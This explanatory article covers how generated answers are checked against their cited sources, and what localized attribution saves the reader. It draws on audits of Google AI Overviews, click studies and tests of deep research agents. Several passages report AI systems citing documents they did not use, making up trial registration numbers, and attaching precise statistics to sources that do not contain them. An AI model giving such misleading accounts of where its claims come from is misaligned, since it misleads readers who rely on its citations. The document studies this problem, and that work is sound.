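# Checking language-model answers against their sources, and how localized attribution is meant to reduce the reading

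## What checking a generated claim against its source involves

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Many products built on these models, such as AI search engines and assistants that answer questions about an uploaded file, use documents to supplement what the model learned in training. They fetch the documents or take them from the user, then include them in the model's input when it writes an answer. Researchers call this grounded generation. The answer usually includes citations, small numbered links to the pages that should support it.

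An attribution links a piece of generated text to the source text that supposedly supports it. Most citations point to a whole page, so a reader who doubts a sentence has to open the page and search it. Localized attribution points to the specific sentences or phrases relevant to the claim. How much this helps depends on what a check involves and which part takes the most time.

### Why a citation does not guarantee support

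The model usually writes both the sentence and the link to its source, and nothing forces the two to match. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, point to earlier studies in which models given retrieved documents added information from elsewhere, ignored the documents or even contradicted them. Even when the source supports the sentence, the model may have added the link afterwards. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, found that up to 57% of citations did not reflect actual use of the cited document. The model already had an answer from training, and the cited document agreed with it. Such a citation can be correct without showing where the sentence came from.

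Supported and unsupported sentences in a generated answer can look the same on screen. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) reproduces an answer about the James Webb Space Telescope. One sentence says the telescope took "the first direct image of an exoplanet" and a picture of the Pillars of Creation, a star-forming region, and is followed by two links. The first leads to a NASA page reporting instead that researchers had used Webb to confirm an exoplanet for the first time. The second leads to a CNN page that supports only the claim about the Pillars. The next sentence in the answer, about a plan to study an interstellar object, has a single link, which fully supports it.

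AI products continued to make errors of this kind after 2023. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and led by the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. According to the EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, and 31% had serious sourcing problems (missing, misleading or incorrect attributions). The companies behind these assistants have since replaced their models.

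The newer models still guess, though some do it far less than others. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, tests factual recall. Its "hallucination rate" is wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct, including partly right answers and refusals. In late October 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published three weeks later.

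Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, and its 11% rate applies only to the other 42%, so it gave wrong answers on about 5% of the whole test. The benchmark involves no citations, so it doesn't measure how often citations fail. But it does show that many leading models often make up a fact when they lack one, which is one way an unsupported sentence can get into an answer.

### Existence, support and truth

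Readers tend to run three questions together. Does the cited source exist? Does it support the claim? Is the claim true?

Clicking the link is usually enough to confirm that a source exists, but a reader has to read the source to see whether it supports the claim. Establishing that the claim is true takes further checking, because the source itself may be wrong. Gao and colleagues avoid the term "fact-checking" for their own work for this reason. Liu and colleagues likewise distinguish verifiability, a word they take from Wikipedia's policies, from factuality: a citation lets readers look at the source and decide for themselves whether to trust it.

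A true sentence can also lack support. Liu and colleagues count every generated statement about the outside world as worth verifying, however obvious, so even "The Pope is Catholic" needs a citation. They reasonably point out that generated statements can be wrong and that not every reader finds the same things obvious.

Localized attribution can help a reader check whether a source supports a claim by pointing to the exact sentence, but it doesn't show whether that sentence is true.

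### One check, step by step

Suppose someone asks an assistant about the nasal cycle, the way airflow alternates between the nostrils. Part of the reply reads: "It switches sides about every 45 minutes during sleep, which prevents a buildup of mucus." A link leads to an article. The sentence is adapted from an example that Gao and colleagues used to instruct RARR, their system for finding evidence for generated text and correcting the text where the evidence disagrees. A careful reader would go through these steps:

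1. Choose the claim. The sentence makes two, one about an interval and one about a purpose. Each is an atomic claim, a statement of a single fact, and each needs its own verdict.
2. Resolve the pronouns. "It" stands for the congestion that moves from one nostril to the other. Rewriting a phrase so that it makes sense alone is known as decontextualization.
3. Open the source.
4. Find the passage. Searching the page for "45 minutes" may turn up nothing, since the sentence that matters gives the interval in hours.
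5. Compare. In the article, the pattern switches on average about every two hours, and the passage does not mention sleep.
6. Judge. The claim about the interval fails. The passage contains nothing at all about mucus, so the reader has to go through the rest of the article before calling that claim unsupported.
7. Look nearby for qualifications. The two-hour figure comes from what the article calls a "small 2016 study". If the assistant had written "about every two hours", the source would have supported it, but the reader would have missed how thin the evidence was.

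Localized attribution helps readers find the relevant passage faster, and it also saves them time opening the source if the interface shows the passage beside the answer. They still have to compare the claim with the passage and judge whether the passage supports it. Qualifications could become harder to find, because a pointer that covers only the words "about every 2 hours" leaves out the mention of the small study in the same sentence.

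The claim about mucus is harder to check because the article may contain no evidence for it. If a system returns no passage, either the article has none or the system missed it, and the reader has to read the article to find out which. So localized attribution reduces the reading most when the answer is right and the reader only wants to confirm it.

The verification burden is the time and effort all this takes. Annotators trained by Liu and colleagues took about four minutes per answer with at least one citation, including the time they spent rating its fluency and usefulness. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, divides the checking of scientific papers into similar steps and adds another, recovering unstated assumptions. Ma also notes that every new reader must repeat the work. Saving a little effort on each check therefore adds up when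 many people read the same text, but not when one person reads an answer once.

### How small the pieces are

Attribution has two kinds of granularity. Output granularity is how small a piece of the answer gets its own attribution, and source granularity is how small a piece of the source the attribution points to. A system can be fine-grained in one and coarse in the other. For instance, numbered links after each sentence give every sentence its own attribution but send the reader to an entire document. *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025) calls document-level attribution "not useful for humans" and tests each sentence of the source separately.

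Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues (2025), in *LAQuer*, estimated how much text a reader faces with units of different sizes. They used news summaries in which people had marked which parts of the source articles matched which parts of the summary. The last column of the table gives their averages. "Phrases" here are spans, or continuous stretches of text that can be as short as a word.

| Piece of the answer | Piece of the source | Characters to read |
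|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | Whole documents | no estimate |
| Sentence | Whole documents | 7,227 |
| Sentence | Sentences | 485 |
| Sentence | Phrases | 231 |
| Phrase stating one fact | Phrases | 128 |

Most of the saving comes from pointing the reader to source sentences instead of whole documents, which removes more than nine tenths of the reading. Narrowing the text further saves only a few hundred characters. The figures also describe an ideal case, because people made the links. A program may pick the wrong phrase, and the reader would still have just as little to read.

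### Measuring support

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the standard test of support. Given a source passage *P*, a statement *s* is "attributable to identified sources" (AIS) if an ordinary listener would agree with the sentence "According to *P*, *s*".

In the main example, a system generates the statement "he was 25 years old" about the musician George Harrison. The rater expands this to the full claim that Harrison was 25 when the album *Wonderwall Music* came out. A Wikipedia paragraph that gives Harrison's date of birth (February 1943) and the month of the album's release (November 1968) counts as support, although it doesn't mention the number 25. Support therefore includes what a source implies, and raters can disagree about how much they may infer or assume. For example, the running times of three *Lord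 of the Rings* films add up to 558 minutes, but to accept that total for the trilogy, a rater has to know that it consists of those three films and assume that every running time is for the cinema version.

For a longer text, Gao and colleagues have people score each sentence 1 or 0 and take the average, which gives the percentage of fully supported sentences. Human scoring is slow. *Attributed Question Answering* (2022) used five trained raters per item and took the majority vote. AutoAIS replaces the raters with a natural language inference (NLI) model, which estimates how likely it is that one text follows from another. In the version of Gao and colleagues, the formula is:

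AutoAIS = average over all sentences *s* of ( the highest NLI(*e*, *s*) among the evidence snippets *e* )

Here NLI(*e*, *s*) is the model's probability that snippet *e* implies sentence *s*. Hirsch and colleagues use a yes-or-no verdict instead of a probability and apply it to single facts.

Neither score measures the quality of individual citations, so Liu and colleagues defined two further measures. Citation recall is the share of statements whose citations fully support them. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. A citation that supports only part of a statement counts towards precision only if the statement's citations together support all of it and none does so alone.

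Take an invented answer of five sentences:

| Sentence | Its citations | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One page, which covers all of it | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| 2 | Two pages, each covering half | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| 3 | Two pages, one covering half, one irrelevant | No | 0 of 2 |
| 4 | None | No | none to count |
| 5 | Two pages, one covering all of it, one irrelevant | Yes | 1 of 2 |

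Recall is 3 out of 5, or 60%. Precision is 4 out of 7, or 57%. AIS is also 60% if none of the cited pages supports sentence 4. But Gao and colleagues judge each sentence against all the evidence for the answer, so if the page cited for sentence 1 also supported sentence 4, AIS would rise to 80% while recall stayed at 60%. For AutoAIS, suppose the highest probabilities for the five sentences are 0.95, 0.40, 0.30, 0.05 and 0.90, which average 0.52. Sentence 2 lowers the average even though its two pages together support it, because the formula scores one snippet at a time and neither page covers the whole sentence.

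Sentences that contain several facts also make precision harder to measure. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes a case where one page supports a whole sentence and a second page supports one of its claims. Scoring by sentence marks the second citation as redundant, even though it might help a reader. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023), which automated these measures, reports that its NLI model could not detect partial support and so gave lower precision than human raters did. Researchers have since tried using language models as judges and scoring single claims instead of sentences, but the survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) still treats human evaluation as the gold standard.

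Liu and colleagues introduced recall and precision for an audit of four search engines that wrote their own answers: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. They put 1,450 queries to each between late February and late March 2023, and 34 annotators judged the answers. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences (recall), and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). YouChat's recall of 11.1% lowered the average considerably; the other three engines averaged 65%.

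The annotators also rated how helpful each answer seemed, and engines with higher helpfulness ratings tended to have lower citation precision (a correlation of −0.96 across the four engines). Four engines are very few for a correlation, but Liu and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Bing Chat, which had the highest precision, often copied or closely paraphrased its sources, even when they did not answer the question. Engines that strayed further from their sources had more freedom to write something that sounded like an answer. Readers who checked only the answers that seemed least helpful would therefore have tended to check those with the most precise citations.

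## Google's AI Overviews: unsupported claims and unopened links

AI Overviews are generated answers that appear on many Google search pages, usually above the ordinary results. Google launched them in 2024 and reports that more than 2 billion people now see them. Overviews appear by default, even to people who only want a list of links, whereas people who used the search engines in the 2023 audit had chosen an AI product.

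AI Overviews are a form of grounded generation. According to Google's guide for website owners, they draw on retrieved web pages and link to them. Two audits from 2026 tested whether the linked pages support the text. In one, 11% of claims lacked support, and in the other, which covered health questions, an estimated 43% of cited statements did.

### An audit of trending searches

For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) collected Google's results for 55,393 queries from its public list of trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Their program ran every search from the same place in Virginia, with a new browser profile each time so that earlier searches could not affect later ones. An overview appeared for 7,583 queries (13.7%), including 64.7% of questions and 9.5% of other queries. Just over half of the queries were about sports, so the sample reflects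 what was in the news more than what people usually look up.

A language model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, checked the overviews in two steps. It first split each overview into atomic claims and replaced pronouns with names. One overview gave the dates, venues, times and TV channels for the 2026 NFL Draft, the event where American football teams pick new players, in a few lines. The model turned it into 13 claims, including "The 2026 NFL Draft will be broadcast on ABC."

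The model then compared each claim with the text of all the pages the overview cited and gave the claim one of five labels. The examples in the table are from the audit.

| Label | Claim in an overview | What the cited pages contained | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar, for the screenplay of *Sinners* | The same statement | 84.6% |
| Vague | The 2026 Oscars would end around 10:30 p.m. | That finishing time for the 2025 ceremony, and a typical length of three and a half hours | 4.4% |
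| Ambiguous | *Good Grief* was Dan Levy's 2024 debut as a film director | One page dating the film to 2023 and another to 2024 | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | Artemis II, a crewed mission, orbits the Moon | A statement that it would loop around the Moon without going into orbit | 2.7% |
| Omitted | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS | Other ticket sellers, but no mention of AXS | 7.0% |

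Xu and colleagues count the clear and vague claims as supported and the rest as unsupported. By that standard, 11.0% of 98,020 claims were unsupported. Unsupported claims are not necessarily false. For example, AXS may well sell Coachella tickets.

Two annotators checked the claims the model had extracted from a sample of 100 overviews and found fault with only 24 of 1,379. But the model had missed 273 facts, about one in six, and those never reached the second step. In the NFL example, it listed ABC, NFL Network and ESPN Deportes as broadcasters but left out ESPN itself.

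To test the labels, the annotators judged 100 claims again, 20 for each label, and agreed with the model on 98. In both disagreements, the model's label was too favorable. They agreed with all 60 of its ambiguous, incorrect and omitted labels, so overly strict labeling does not seem to explain the 11%. But 20 claims per label is a small sample. If one in ten of the model's "omitted" labels were wrong, a sample of 20 would still contain no errors about one time in eight.

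The 11% could also be too high because the program did not read pages on YouTube, Facebook, Reddit and similar sites, which made up 14% of the citations. It would have missed any support there. Xu and colleagues calculated that the rate would fall to about 5.3% in the most favorable case for Google, where such pages support every incorrect or omitted claim in the overviews that cite them.

Timing also caused false alarms. The program often read the cited pages hours or days after the overview appeared, and by then a weather forecast might have changed. In the climate category, where most overviews were about the weather, only 48% of claims passed, compared with 77% to 95% in the other categories.

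### How many unsupported claims a reader faces

The 7,491 overviews that the model could check contained 10,816 unsupported claims, or about 1.4 each. An average overview had about 13 claims and cited about 8 pages. Nothing in the text marks the unsupported claims, so a reader who wants to find them has to check all 13. If the reader can't tell which page should support which claim, that could mean about 100 comparisons between a claim and a page.

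About 42% of overviews had no unsupported claims, and the other 58% averaged about 2.5 each. In the most favorable case for Google, the overall average falls to 0.7 unsupported claims per overview. It rises to about 1.7 if the facts the model missed were unsupported as often as the ones it extracted.

Omitted claims make up 63% of the unsupported ones. To check one, such as the claim about mucus in the nasal cycle example, the reader has to search every source. A pointer to the contradicting sentence would quickly show the reader that a claim is incorrect, but incorrect claims are only 24% of the unsupported ones. So localized attribution would mainly help with the 11 or 12 claims in an average overview that the sources support.

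Checking one overview is also of limited use to later readers, because the text and sources change. Xu and colleagues often entered the same query on different days, and only 0.06% of successive pairs of overviews had identical text. Only 0.24% cited the same set of pages, and on average two successive overviews shared only about 16% of their combined sources. Even where the facts stayed the same, someone verifying the new version would have had mostly new pages to read.

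### An audit of health questions

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, tested longer and harder queries. Between 16 and 18 September 2026, they submitted 3,611 questions to Google from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations that OpenAI published for testing language models. Google returned an overview for 96.4% of the questions, and the 3,474 overviews with usable text averaged 283 words.

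Google divides an overview into paragraphs and bullet points, each with its own links. In this audit, Agnoli and colleagues treated each of these blocks as one statement, a larger unit than an atomic claim. They used HallOumi, an openly available classifier that estimates how likely it is that a source supports a sentence. A sentence passed if HallOumi estimated at least a 50% probability that some passage on one of the pages linked from its block supported it. A statement passed if at least half of its factual sentences passed.

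One statement that failed was an overview's instruction to a parent to keep their child awake after a bump to the head. None of the pages linked from the statement contained that instruction.

The table shows what happened to all 24,060 statements. The last column divides each count by the number of overviews.

| Kind of statement | Number | Share of all statements | Average per overview |
|---|---|---|---|
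| Cited, and a linked page supports it | 5,735 | 23.8% | 1.7 |
| Cited, and no linked page supports it | 6,440 | 26.8% | 1.9 |
| Factual, but without a citation | 4,996 | 20.8% | 1.4 |
| Cited, but a linked page could not be read | 2,618 | 10.9% | 0.8 |
| Headings and conversational text | 4,271 | 17.8% | 1.2 |

The first two rows contain the 12,175 statements that HallOumi could score, and it judged 47.1% of them supported. That figure is probably too low. Two people judged 100 statements by hand and found 67 supported, of which HallOumi had recognized only 51 (a sensitivity of 76.1%). Of the 33 that they found unsupported, it had correctly rejected 30 (a specificity of 90.9%). A standard formula from medical screening uses these two rates to estimate the true share:

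corrected share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 0.567

After the correction, about 56.7% of the scorable statements had support, with a 95% confidence interval from 45.3% to 68.6%. The interval is wide because the correction depends on only 100 judgments. Each person judged a different set of statements, so it isn't known how often they would have agreed. At the corrected share, an average health overview has about 1.5 cited statements that their links do not support, with a range of 1.1 to 1.9 across the interval.

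Uncited statements, which give the reader no link to follow, add another 1.4 per overview. Of the overviews for high-risk questions, where a poor answer could do more harm, 17.6% had no citations at all, compared with 6.4% for low-risk questions. The difference was much smaller among shorter questions (7.5% against 4.3%).

HealthBench also includes criteria that physicians wrote for each question, with points for what a good answer should contain and penalties for errors. Agnoli and colleagues used the language model GPT-4.1 to grade the overviews against these criteria. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Where the physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of overviews made at least one such claim.

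Overviews with a larger share of supported statements did not score higher on accuracy (the correlation was 0.01), and overviews without any citations scored about as well as the rest on accuracy and completeness combined. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Google's model may answer mainly from what it learned in training, or may write the answer first and look for matching pages afterwards. Either explanation would fit Wallat and colleagues' finding that a model can cite a document it did not actually use.

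But the lack of a correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Missing content accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy points, and checking a sentence against its source can't show what the answer left out. HallOumi's judgments also differed from people's on 19 of the 100 statements, and that much error would tend to hide a modest relationship. Among single questions of at most 44 words, the correlation with the combined score for accuracy and completeness was small but positive, at 0.06.

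### Why the two rates differ

Even after the correction, the health audit's rate of unsupported text is about four times the rate Xu and colleagues found. The subject of the questions does not explain the difference, because health had the highest share of supported claims of any category in the trending searches, at 94.8%, though that category included only 74 overviews.

The form of the questions may matter more. Three quarters of the trending queries had three words or fewer, while the median HealthBench question had 31. Support in the health audit was slightly higher for simple questions (52.2%) than for the most complex (46.3%), and limiting the analysis to single questions of 44 words or fewer raised overall support only from 47.1% to 49.9%. But 44 words is still very long for a web search. Agnoli and colleagues also mention an evaluation by Oumi, the company behind HallOumi, which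 *The New York Times* reported in April 2026. Oumi ran the same classifier on other overviews and found 67% of statements supported, about 20 points more than in the health audit. Different questions could account for much of that gap, though the procedure or Google's model may also have changed.

The audits also differed in strictness. HallOumi rejected many statements that people accepted, and correcting for this lowers the unsupported share from 52.9% to 43.3%. Xu and colleagues accepted vague support. If they had counted all vaguely supported claims as unsupported, such as the one about when the 2026 Oscars would end, their unsupported share would have been 15.4%.

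The size of the unit being checked can make a check too strict or too lenient. HallOumi compared a whole sentence with one stretch of text at a time, so a sentence that combined facts from two pages could fail even if the pages together supported all of it. AutoAIS has the same problem, and splitting the sentence into atomic claims avoids it. In the health audit, a paragraph could pass even when half of its sentences had no support.

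For a reader, the most important difference between the audits is which pages they consulted. Xu and colleagues compared a claim with all the pages the overview cited, while Agnoli and colleagues used only the pages linked from the statement.

Suppose the overview about the NFL Draft links its line on TV channels to a page that contains only the schedule, while a page cited elsewhere in the overview lists the channels. Xu and colleagues would label the claims about channels clear, but Agnoli and colleagues would call the line unsupported. The stricter comparison is closer to what readers find when they click, because the link takes them to a page without the channels and they have to give up or try the other pages one by one. Neither group scored the same overviews both ways, so nobody knows how much of the gap this difference in method explains.

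The two kinds of failure need different repairs. If the support is on another cited page, better attribution could correct the link without changing the answer. If no cited page supports the claim, the system has to find a new source, or rewrite or remove the claim.

### How often people open the links

This matters to readers only if they check, and few seem to open the cited pages. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) studied the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025, a year or more before the two audits. The participants had agreed to install software that recorded the pages they visited. They belonged to a panel that the polling company Ipsos recruits by postal address to make it as representative as possible. The researchers work at Pew Research Center, which had published the main results in 2025.

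The software used for Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) recorded the web addresses people visited but not what was on their screens. To find out which searches produced an overview, the researchers ran them all again in April 2025. They saved the links on the first page of results and up to three of the sources each overview cited. They counted a click when the next address a person visited matched a saved link. If that link appeared both in the results and among the overview's sources, they counted it as a click on the overview's source.

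The participants visited Google search pages 91,121 times, and about 18% of their searches produced an overview. On pages with an overview, they clicked a cited source in 1% of visits and an ordinary search result in 8%. On pages without one, they clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits. They were also more likely to stop browsing after a page with an overview (26% of visits) than after a page without one (16%).

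People might click less on search pages with overviews because overviews appear for different kinds of search, such as questions with a short answer. Chapekis and colleagues therefore used a regression that controlled for query length, whether the query began with a question word, whether it contained both a noun and a verb, and how often each person tended to click. People still clicked fewer results when an overview was present, although the difference was smaller for longer queries. The researchers make no causal claim, since people who saw overviews may have differed in ways the regression did not cover.

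Google called the Pew study's methodology flawed and its queries unrepresentative of search traffic, according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) has since found in a randomized experiment that overviews reduce clicks. The 1,065 participants, all desktop Chrome users recruited in the United States, installed a browser extension in January 2026. For some of them, the extension hid every overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. On searches where Google produced an overview, people who could see it made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, against 0.61 for those who couldn't. The share of these searches without such a click was 72% when the overview was visible and 54% when it was hidden. Both groups were equally satisfied with Google Search afterwards.

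The experiment also suggests that the panel study missed some clicks. People in the experiment left Google for an outside site in 28% of searches with an overview, while the panel study counted a click on any source or result in about 9% of visits. The samples differ, and the experiment counted searches while the panel study counted page visits. But the panel study's researchers could only identify a click if the link was still there when they repeated the search in April, and they left out sources beyond the first three.

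The true share of visits that led to a cited source could therefore have been above 1%. Agarwal and Sen combined clicks from anywhere on the page, so their results do not give a better figure. Search Engine Land's *Most users only read a third of Google’s AI Overviews* describes a usability study in which 7.4% of desktop searchers and 19% of mobile searchers clicked a citation, but those are shares of people rather than visits.

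The figures show that most people who see an overview never open the pages it cites, so they can't have compared its claims with the full sources. This doesn't mean they believed the overview. They may have skipped it, known the answer already, not cared enough to check, or checked by running another search. A click doesn't show that someone was checking either, because people also follow links to read more.

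This limits what localized attribution can do if it only takes effect after a click. A link to the exact sentence shortens the check for readers who follow it but doesn't help those who stay on the results page. Displaying the sentence next to the claim could help them too. Easier checks might also persuade more people to click, but none of these studies varied how precise the links were.

### Links that scroll to a passage

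Google already uses a form of localized attribution. Xu and colleagues found that links in overviews can carry a text fragment, a short piece of text from the cited page that the browser looks for when it opens the page. *URL Fragment Text Directives*, a draft specification by the web standards group WICG with editors from Google, defines the format as the page's address, followed by the marker `#:~:text=` and the words to find. If the browser finds the words, it draws the reader's attention to them, for example by scrolling to the passage and highlighting it.

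One of the pages cited for the claim that Artemis II orbits the Moon explained that the mission "will not land on the moon or even go into lunar orbit". A link to that page with the words "even go into lunar orbit" after the marker would take the reader to the sentence that contradicts the claim.

The only figure on how common these links are is for AI Mode, Google's conversational search, not AI Overviews. In *What 15.7 million AI Mode citations say about getting quoted by Google*, Fernandez (2026) reports that 47.7% of the citations in one dataset pointed to a specific passage. The dataset belongs to Pillarbase, which sells tools for tracking AI citations and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

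Text fragments depend on the exact wording of the page. If the publisher edits the sentence after Google creates the link, the browser finds no match and opens the page without highlighting the sentence. This is especially likely on pages that change constantly, such as weather forecasts.

It is also unclear how often the highlighted passage supports the claim. Xu and colleagues had their model check each claim against the full text of all the cited pages, with the fragments as a hint about which passage Google meant. Agnoli and colleagues also searched each linked page in full. A claim could therefore pass either audit even if its link scrolled the reader to an irrelevant paragraph. The reader would then have to search the rest of the page, as with an ordinary link.

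## AI research reports: citations that exist but do not support the claim

A deep research agent is a system in which a language model plans its own searches, reads the results over many steps and writes a long report with links. It can cite more than 100 pages, while an AI Overview cites about 8 on average. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) counted the links in answers to 100 research questions. OpenAI's agent gave about 41 per question and Google's about 113, compared with 3 to 24 for models that had only a search tool.

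In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026), graduate students took about 10 minutes to check each sentence from a deep research system. Their task was harder than a reader's, because they had to search everything one part of the system had received and choose among six verdicts. At that pace, 41 citations would take almost seven hours. At two minutes each, they would still take 82 minutes.

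### A cheap check and an expensive one

Programs can check whether a cited source exists. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) measured how much checking remains after that. Jeong gave three models with downloadable weights questions that biomedical research has not settled, such as whether a certain kind of therapy can slow Alzheimer's disease. Because the questions had no accepted answer, the models could not simply reproduce an expected source. They could search ten biomedical databases for up to ten rounds before answering.

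For the first level of the audit, a program looked up each identifier, such as a paper's number in the PubMed database, and noted whether a record came back. Only about 35 of 4,863 identifiers (0.7%) had no record. More than 99% of identifiers from DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6 were real, compared with only 84.7% from GLM-5.1, mostly because GLM-5.1 made up registration numbers for clinical trials. Jeong's first attempt overstated fabrication more than tenfold because it counted temporary refusals by the databases as missing records.

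The second level of checking is whether the paper supports the claim, and no lookup can settle that. Asked about the long-term safety of mRNA vaccines, one model wrote that efficacy against symptomatic Covid-19 had stayed at about 91% and cited PubMed record 34407296. The record exists, but it is for an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. The efficacy figure was roughly right, and the answer named the right trial.

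Jeong had GLM-5.1 read the title and abstract of every real source and judge how well it supported the claim, then repeated the audit with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The columns for full and partial support use GLM-5.1's verdicts.

| Model that gave the citations | Real citations | Full support | Partial support | No support (GLM-5.1) | No support (Opus 4.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 41.2% | 45.8% | 13.1% | 7.6% |
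| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 29.8% | 49.9% | 20.2% | 13.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 4.1% | 39.2% | 56.7% | 64.9% |
| All three | 4,649 | 37.4% | 46.7% | 15.9% | 10.6% |

Jeong calls the unsupportive citations "wrong-paper", but they include papers on the right topic that don't support the claim. Reading only abstracts does not seem to have inflated their number, since a recheck of 149 citations against the full text gave 16.1%. The bigger uncertainty is whether the model judges were right. In a small check, people without biomedical training flagged fewer citations and often disagreed with the models, and no experts have reviewed the citations yet. Jeong's text gives 28.1% for partial support in one place, but the table gives 46.7%, and only that figure adds up to 100% with the other two.

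At the overall rates, a report with 41 citations would have about 15 that fully support their claims, 19 that partially support them and 7 that do not support them. The partial ones may take the most work to check, because the reader has to find out which part of each claim the paper covers.

For ordinary web links, Rao and colleagues automated the first check with a tool of 83 lines of code. It requests each page and, if the page is missing, looks for a copy in the Wayback Machine, a web archive. Between 3% and 13% of the addresses that the models and agents gave were dead and had no archived copy, so they had probably never existed. When three models could use the tool to correct their own answers, dead links fell from 5–16% to under 1%. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visits. When a link works, the reader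 still has to do the second check.

### How often long reports fail the second check

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, found the same gap in web research. They ran 14 models as research agents and checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence citing it. All of GPT-5.4's links worked and 94% led to a relevant page, but only 48% led to a page that supported the facts. Across the 11 proprietary models, the share of links with factual support ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. The developers of these models have since released newer ones.

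More searching made the citations worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of citations that passed fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and led to relevant pages. The researchers suggest that models lose track of which fact came from which page when they have read too many pages.

The scoring may account for part of this decline. Like the health audit, it tested each link separately, which counts against sentences that combine facts from several pages. An agent that reads more may write more such sentences. The program also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, though the citation may not have been for all of them.

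Hirsch and colleagues tested three leading open-source systems on 20 research questions. Even when they judged a sentence's citations together, many of the sentences that needed a citation lacked full support: 41% in Nvidia's AI-Q, 72% in MS-Agent and 93% in TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model.

### Where the errors enter

Each of these systems divides the work among several agents. Searchers collect and condense web pages, researchers write notes from what the searchers found, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. To find out where a faulty sentence went wrong, Hirsch and colleagues started with the agent that wrote it and compared the sentence with everything that agent had received. They looked for four kinds of error:

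- Nothing in the agent's input fully supported the sentence (a hallucination).
- The support came from input that had no citation.
- The input had a citation, but the agent left it out.
- The agent kept some of the necessary citations and lost others.

If they found none of these, they moved back to the agent that had written the input and repeated the test until they found an error or reached the original web page. A language model made the judgments, which matched those of human annotators 76% of the time on a sample of 50 sentences.

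In AI-Q, 85% of the errors in the final reports began with the orchestrator, although it made mistakes in only 31% of its sampled sentences, against 71% for the researcher agents. Much of what the researcher agents write never reaches the report. About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were hallucinations, and most of the rest were missing or incomplete citations, where the system had evidence for the sentence but didn't give the reader the link. Some of MS-Agent's citations pointed to the system's internal notes, which a reader cannot open. By contrast, 95% of TrajectoryKit's errors were hallucinations, often a precise statistic attached to a source that did not contain it.

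Errors were rare when the text stayed close to one document. AI-Q's searchers made mistakes in 4% of the excerpts they took from single pages, but in 62% of sentences that summarized all the results of a search. Hirsch and colleagues therefore tried giving the orchestrator the excerpts instead of the researchers' notes. On 50 questions, this raised the share of fully supported sentences from 64.5% to 69.7%. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised it to 69.6%. Each figure has a standard error of about 3 to 4 points, so the gains could partly be chance. About 30% of sentences still lacked full support.

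### Who does the checking

*From Verification Burden to Trusted Collaboration* (Nogueira, Geyer and colleagues, 2025) reports how eight researchers in computer science, biology, English and political science said they use language models to review literature. They checked the output at every stage: whether the suggested papers were relevant, whether the summaries were accurate, and whether later rewriting had changed the meaning. Rewriting could also attach a citation to a different idea, so a citation they had already checked might need checking again. Because they worked in several separate chats, they had no lasting record of what they had verified.

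A biology postdoc described copying titles into Google Scholar, which confirms only that a paper exists, and said of the model, "I wish I could trust it, but I can't." A biology professor valued NotebookLM, Google's tool for working with uploaded documents, because it links "to the place in the paper" behind a statement. Nogueira and colleagues make this kind of link, called localized attribution, one of their design goals. They did not time any of the checks, and their sample of eight people who already use these tools can't show how common such habits are.

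A larger survey, reported in *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), suggests that many researchers check less. Of the 94 researchers who gave valid answers, 87% used AI tools in their work. Among authors, 41.5% admitted copying reference entries without checking them, and 77% of peer reviewers did not check references thoroughly.

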